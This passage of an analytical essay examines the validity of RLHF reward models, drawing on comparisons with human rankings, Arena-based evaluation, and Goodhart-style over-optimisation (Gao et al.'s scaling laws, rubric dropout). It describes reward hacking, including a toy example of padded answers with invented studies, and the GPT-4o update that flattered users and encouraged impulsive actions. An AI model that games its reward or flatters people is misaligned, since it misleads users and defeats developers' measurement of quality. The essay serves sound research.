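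The reward models therefore agree with each other more than they agree with people, which is what a shared method would produce. If the rankings came from normally distributed scores, the τ of 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 with people would correspond roughly to ordinary correlations of 0.76 and 0.44. If the reward models also shared one common component and otherwise erred independently, averaging more and more of them would remove the independent errors. The average would still correlate with the human ranking at only 0.44/√0.76, or about 0.50, because the rest of the common component would be unrelated to that ranking.

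Some individual gaps are large. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Human sexual activity" came 45th for people and 5,913th for the reward models, and "Black people" came about 203rd and 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that training to avoid harmful responses taught the reward models to give lower scores to words that often appear in rejected texts.

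The human ranking is a doubtful standard for response quality, though. The website's visitors are volunteers, they see pictures, and they answer a looser question than the one given to the reward models. Single words are also very different from the paragraphs that reward models are trained on. The comparison is better evidence that these reward models share something besides human preferences than that any of them misjudges ordinary responses.

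### Identical choices and different base models

The ten reward models came from five developers, but all were built on either Gemma or Llama. In a regression on how closely the models' rankings matched, similarity in RewardBench position explained most of the pattern, and sharing a base model explained a little more. The role of the base model remained uncertain because reward models with the same base usually shared other things too.

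*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences using lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "family" and "friends"). Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the difference reversed, as it should if the reward models differ in what they value and not just in how common they find a word. The original Gemma and Llama models, before any reward training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words.

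They then trained small reward models on the same choices, with the same settings and the Bradley–Terry loss, changing only the base model. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, stabilised about a third of the way through, and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, the Llama-based and Gemma-based models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

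A reward score for an unfamiliar kind of answer therefore depends partly on what the language model learned before it was trained on judges' choices. Those choices leave many scores undetermined. Few judges compare "love" with "freedom", for example, so the relative scores of the two words come from the base model. If ten reward models built on Llama all prefer one answer, they may all have inherited that preference from Llama, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is better.

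### Nineteen named outputs

ArmoRM, the reward model whose scores for long and short answers Reber and colleagues examined, allows something closer to a full matrix because it gives each response 19 separate scores, with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, before combining them into one with weights that depend on the prompt. An unreviewed forum post tests whether the 19 scores measure the qualities they are named after. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written by or with the help of language models, so its figures need more caution than published ones.

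The post mainly claims that only one of the 19 outputs, readability, predicted human choices on 800 pairs from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, while 17 did on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings collected by the chip maker Nvidia. The author concludes that whether a named output can be interpreted depends on the data used to test it.

The counts do not support so sharp a contrast. To count as valid, an output had to pick the chosen response in at least 65% of pairs and meet two statistical conditions. With 800 pairs, random guessing would usually score within about 3.5 points of 50%. The outputs for depth (61.3%), truthfulness (59.9%) and honesty (56.8%) therefore also beat chance on the Anthropic data, bringing the total there to at least four. On HelpSteer2, four of the outputs that the post counts as valid scored between 57.8% and 64.3%, below its own threshold.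 The standard seems to have been stricter for the Anthropic data, where ArmoRM did badly.

The 800 pairs are also the first in the file, not a random sample, and the dataset mixes choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one. The helpfulness score was right only 42.9% of the time, and it could well predict the wrong response when judges are choosing the less harmful one. Five of ArmoRM's outputs also have the same names as HelpSteer2's five rating scales, so ArmoRM may have learned from similar ratings. HelpSteer2 would then be a less independent test than the post assumes.

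The most useful part of the audit tests discriminant validity. It used HelpSteer2 pairs in which one rating differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale and the other four differed by at most one. On the pairs that differed in verbosity, the verbosity output picked the more verbose response 95% of the time. On 200 pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness output was right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the engagement output and 71% each for safety, harmlessness and instruction following. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the helpfulness output should have done best. With 200 pairs, the gap could be due to chance, but even a tie would mean that the "helpfulness" output is no better at identifying the more helpful response than the "safety" output.

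Correlations within ArmoRM support the same conclusion. Across 1,600 responses, helpfulness scores correlated with correctness scores at 0.94, and safety with honesty at 0.86. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so some of the agreement may come from the prompts. For example, answers to a dangerous request may score low on everything. Helpful answers also tend to be correct. But at a correlation of 0.94, the helpfulness and correctness scores can carry little separate information.

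### Predicting which language model people will prefer

Developers mostly want to know which reward model will produce the best language model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measures of a reward model predict this. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of nine reward models, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt ("chosen") with a response at a randomly drawn rank ("rejected"). They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't require scoring new responses during training.

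They put the nine language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days on these and three untrained models. The best of the nine scored 1216 and the original model 1178, which means the best would win about 55% of comparisons against the original. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Since only the reward model varied, differences between the nine beyond sampling error came from the reward models.

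Frick and colleagues had also scored the reward models on various tests beforehand. The best predictor of the outcome was accuracy, the share of earlier Arena votes in which the reward model gave the winning response the higher score. How well a reward model ranked twenty well-known language models overall barely predicted the outcome. Position on RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome among these top reward models. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model.

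The overall rankings may have failed because a reward model might rank the twenty language models correctly without being able to tell which of 16 similar answers from one model is best. Training requires the second ability. For example, the reward model might learn that answers from strong language models have a certain polish, which would help it rank the models but not similar answers from one of them. Borsboom and colleagues were cautious about intelligence because of a similar gap between differences among people and changes within one person.

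Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. The highest of the many correlations they tried, 0.80, was for accuracy on the categories of prompt where a reward model is weaker. With nine reward models, the true value of that correlation could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.96. They note that their results apply to one base model and one training method.

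The choice of outcome matters more for the dispute about quality. Frick and colleagues validated reward models on Arena votes by predicting other Arena votes, so the two measures share a method. They also measured how well each reward model distinguished right answers from wrong ones on problems with checkable solutions. This measure was more independent, and it predicted the votes less well. When they adjusted the Arena results for the style of the answers, the earlier votes became slightly worse predictors, while the correctness measures did equally well. Part of the agreement between the two sets of votes was therefore agreement about style. Accuracy on human votes is good evidence that a reward score forecasts votes, but weaker evidence that it measures quality.

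### Specialised metrics

Researchers in translation and summarisation have built automatic measures of text quality for decades, mostly for one task at a time. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) surveys this work alongside reward modelling, finds that the two fields rarely cite each other, and reports two small experiments comparing their tools.

One test used pairs of translations that were hard to tell apart, and the task was to pick the one that human evaluators had rated higher. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, chose correctly in 86% of pairs from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. From English into German, CometKiwi scored 68% and GPT-4o 61%, though another general model reached 69%. CometKiwi did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese,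 where GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%.

The other experiment concerned whether a summary's claims can be traced to the source article. A model trained on human judgments of this question correlated with new human judgments at 0.59. Several large language models, given the same instructions as the human raters, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50.

So a specialised metric sometimes does better, but neither kind of tool is better everywhere. A realist can explain this as a difference in precision, as when a jeweller's scale weighs a ring more precisely than a bathroom scale. An operationalist can explain it at least as well by pointing out that the summary metric was trained on the same kind of rating that later served as the standard, so it was more likely to reproduce that rating.

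Gehrmann's figures on agreement are more informative. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries, while two human raters agree on only 73%. The language models in the experiment matched the human verdicts on 70% to 74% of summaries. If two judges are each right 72% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on about 60% of summaries and both be wrong on 8%. For two judges with that accuracy to agree on 89%, they must both be wrong on about 22%.

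Some of those shared mistakes are probably errors by the human raters. If raters err independently, 73% agreement between them implies that about one human verdict in six is wrong. Correcting for this raises the language models' accuracy to about 82%, but two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would still agree on only about 71% of summaries. Gehrmann concludes that the two models respond to similar features in the texts.

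*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a multitrait–multimethod matrix for language models' answers to personality questionnaires. It uses human ratings as its main standard because language models that act as judges may share biases with the models they rate. For the same reason, it keeps judges from rating models made by their own provider.

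### Disagreement as error or as a difference in meaning

For a strict operationalist, the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models are different procedures, so their scores define different concepts, and a high score for "love" on one does not contradict a high score for "freedom" on the other. Gehrmann comes close to this position for practical reasons. He doubts that public benchmarks can usefully compare reward models, because the models reflect the policies of the organisations that train them, including what a model should refuse to do.

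A more modest operationalist, who treats scores as forecasts of choices, can still criticize a reward model here. If judges split evenly between "love" and "freedom", a model that scored one word much higher than the other predicted their choices badly.

A realist has to say that when two reward models order a pair of responses differently, at least one of them is wrong about quality, unless the responses are equally good. She may well think that "love" and "freedom" are equally good answers, or that the question has no best answer, so disagreement over one-word answers is only a small problem for her. But she can't say the same when the models disagree about two doses of a medicine.

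Disagreement between instruments does not by itself count against realism. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water give slightly different readings in between, and physicists did not conclude that there were two temperatures. They had reason to keep believing in a single temperature because better instruments, built on different principles, came closer together. The nearest parallel among reward models is that the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based ones narrowed as the number of pairs grew. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the choices contain a stable signal, but the Qwen-based models did not converge with them, and all the models in each comparison learned from the same choices.

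If that panel overlooked the wrong dose, training on more of its choices would make the reward models agree more closely on the wrong answer. The realist needs reward models with different base models and different panels to agree with each other, and with measures that involve no panel, such as tests of a program or the health of patients who followed the advice. She also needs the scores to disagree with measures of things she doesn't count as quality, such as length. Frick and colleagues' measures of correctness are a step in that direction, but they cover only prompts whose answers somebody can check.

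## What happens when the score is optimised

Researchers usually calculate how well measures agree on responses that were not optimised for any of them. Developers then optimise a language model's responses for one of the measures, the reward score, and the measures may no longer agree on them.

In the reflective model, higher quality causes a higher score, so raising the score by other means doesn't improve the response. Similarly, closing your hand around a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Training has this effect whenever a feature other than quality also raises the score r and is easier for the language model to produce. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model produced more and more apologies until its training collapsed.

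Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores, but the scores no longer correspond to what the developers wanted. This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

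### A good ranking and a bad target

Suppose a language model answers a medical question plainly 60% of the time and with careful detail 39.9% of the time. Once in 1,000 times, it gives a long answer padded with invented studies. The qualities of these answers are 0, 1 and −2, and their reward scores are 0, 1 and 4. The padded answer scores so high because judges preferred detailed answers to plain ones and almost never saw a padded one, which would appear in only about one pair in 500, so the reward model extrapolated.

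Among these responses, r and q correlate at 0.93, which most developers would consider excellent. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), as in Raheja and Pochhi's formula, so a lower penalty β means more optimisation.

| Penalty β | Plain | Careful | Padded | Average r | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 62.4% | 3.1% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
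| 0.5 | 9.2% | 45.2% | 45.7% | 2.28 | −0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 3.99 | −1.99 |

A little optimisation improves the answers, but more of it makes them worse while the score keeps rising. Under this formula, average quality changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of q and r among the model's current responses. That covariance is 0.23 before training and −0.05 when β is 1. The score therefore tracks quality in the first row but not in the second, although the reward model and the judges are the same.

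### A gold model in place of people

To see such a fall, researchers need a second measure to compare with the score, and human judgments are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The models are small by current standards, but researchers still copy the design.

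They optimised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of ln(new probability / old probability). For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000.

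If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted were

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score improves, and b sets how fast further optimisation erodes the improvement. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 responses, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score started to fall later in optimisation.

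The constants a and b each correspond to a kind of failure. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, the responses with the highest proxy scores got them partly through quality and partly through noise. With normally distributed noise that has half the variance of the gold score, a gain of 3 points on the proxy brings only 2 on the gold. Gao and colleagues relate this loss to a, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score. But this kind of noise can only slow the gold score's rise, not make it fall. They attribute the fall, and most of b, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

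Gao and colleagues use the output of another network as the ground truth. This is an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, since the "true" reward of a response is whatever the 6-billion-parameter model returns. If that model had learned to score a confident tone highly, a proxy that taught language models to sound confident would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture a second mismatch, between the labels and what people actually intend.

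### Later experiments

The rise and fall also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimisation as persistent across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among samples.

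Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The √ln M law, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the data well, even with a third of the labels randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, though, ln M fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

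Their theory also describes an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons. The average gold score would then equal the average proxy score, whatever responses the language model moved to. Unlike trained networks, an ideal proxy would not give the padded answer a 4 based on comparisons that hardly included it.

The pattern also appears with scores that are formative by design. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. GPT-4o mini marked which checklist items each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to a separate set of health questions. The weaker judge's marks climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Dropping a random 30%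 to 50% of the checklist at each training step made it harder for the model to exploit any one item. In a parallel run on science questions, dropping half raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but its marks still fell from their peak.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a released product. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In one example Lambert gives, it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

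According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including candidate improvements to how the model used memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI reported no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from that of the other changes.

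Before the release, the new model had generally done well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The test with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A language model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the training signal and the test shared a method. Only the expert testers, who used a different method, warned of a problem.

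### Two readings of the gap

Following the argument from error, a realist will say that the falling gold score reveals a quality that the proxy failed to measure. An operationalist will say that the results of two procedures agreed on ordinary responses and differed on unusual ones.

The operationalist's description is sufficient for Gao's experiment, because the gold score is a procedure by design. An experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, recounted by Lambert, shows this more clearly. They split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they optimised a language model against the first reward model, the gains stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. There is no reason to think either half of the data represents quality better. If they had optimised against the second reward model, the first model's scores would presumably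 have lagged behind. A gap alone therefore doesn't show which measure is closer to the truth.

Yang and colleagues try to infer more from the gap. They argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole curve by a constant and couldn't make it bend downwards, so the decline indicates that the answers really got worse. This argument works only if the bias is the same for every answer. For example, the stronger judge might take off 10 points for an opening summary in bullet points, whether or not it is useful. If the share of answers with such a summary grows from 10% to 70% during training, the judge's average mark falls by 6 points even if nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues concede that the curves can't rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also looked at which checklist items the weaker judge credited wrongly.

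Perhaps the better account is the one that predicts where a gap will open. Here the operationalist does well, since the most precise forecasts don't mention quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, altered reward models so that they rewarded headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than before. They predicted that each feature would change in proportion to

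the covariance, among the language model's current responses to a prompt, of that feature with the change in score.

This is the covariance from the padded-answers example, with a feature in place of quality. The predictions explained 82% of the change in the features after 200 steps of training. A rival method, which used only each feature's effect on the reward score, explained 50%, mostly because it missed changes in length.

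Wang and colleagues then forecast the gap between the proxy score and a gold score, the average of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts put the edits in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200, the order of the deliberately altered reward models had reversed, although the order of three real upgrades held. The language model was by then producing different responses, so the old covariances were out of date. Forecasts made from the starting point may therefore fail when over-optimisation is worst.

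The realist also predicts which gaps will close. Collecting more choices from the same judges should close a gap caused by too little data, but not one caused by the judges' own mistakes, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where approval rose but correctness did not. The operationalist can describe the second kind of gap once someone has run the programs or checked the passages, but her account gave her no reason to check those in particular.

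The other prediction is that if responses really are getting worse, unrelated measures of quality should all begin to fall at about the same point in training. A developer could test this in a single run by tracking unit test results, fact-checkers' ratings and users' success a week later. If all three peaked near step 200, a common cause would be a natural explanation. If one peaked at step 100, another at step 400 and the third never, "quality" would look like a name for several merits that happen to go together in ordinary responses. The experiments with gold models can't settle this, because each has only one gold score.

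The realist's diagram doesn't show the other ways a score can rise. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged it. Anyone who expected thumbs-up ratings to reward flattery was relying on what they knew about people rather than on a theory of measurement.

### Fit for ranking, unfit for training

Both sides can agree that evidence for one use of a score may not support another, as Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *Validation of educational assessments* gives a medical example. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen may be a poor way to screen men for prostate cancer, yet doctors can still use it to see whether a treated cancer has returned.

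Ranking existing responses by r mainly requires that the score predict judges' choices among similar responses, and accuracy on new choices is evidence that it does. Training on r also requires that the score predict judges' choices among the responses that training will produce, which don't exist yet. As the padded answer shows, accuracy on ordinary responses, however high, is not evidence for this.

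Whether the score is fit for picking the best response from a batch depends on the size of the batch. In the same example, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers gets a padded one less than 2% of the time, and the average quality of her picks is 0.95, compared with the original 0.40. If she keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000, she gets a padded answer 63% of the time and the average falls to −0.90. A claim that the score is valid for selection therefore has to state how many responses the developer selects from.

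On Borsboom's causal definition, by contrast, a score can remain valid despite over-optimisation, since quality can still affect r when other things raise it too. This position is coherent, but a developer who accepts it can't conclude that a valid score is safe to train on.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to Kane's approach because it uses one word for both the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. His distinction separates two kinds of failure. If a reward model gives 4 to a padded answer that judges would reject, its score doesn't mean what the developer thought, and training only exposed the mistake. The thumbs ratings in ChatGPT probably did mean roughly what they seemed to mean, that a user liked or disliked a reply. OpenAI still regards them as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something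 went wrong. Its mistake was in how it used them in training, because ratings that help developers find bad replies may be a poor guide to which replies a model should learn to write.
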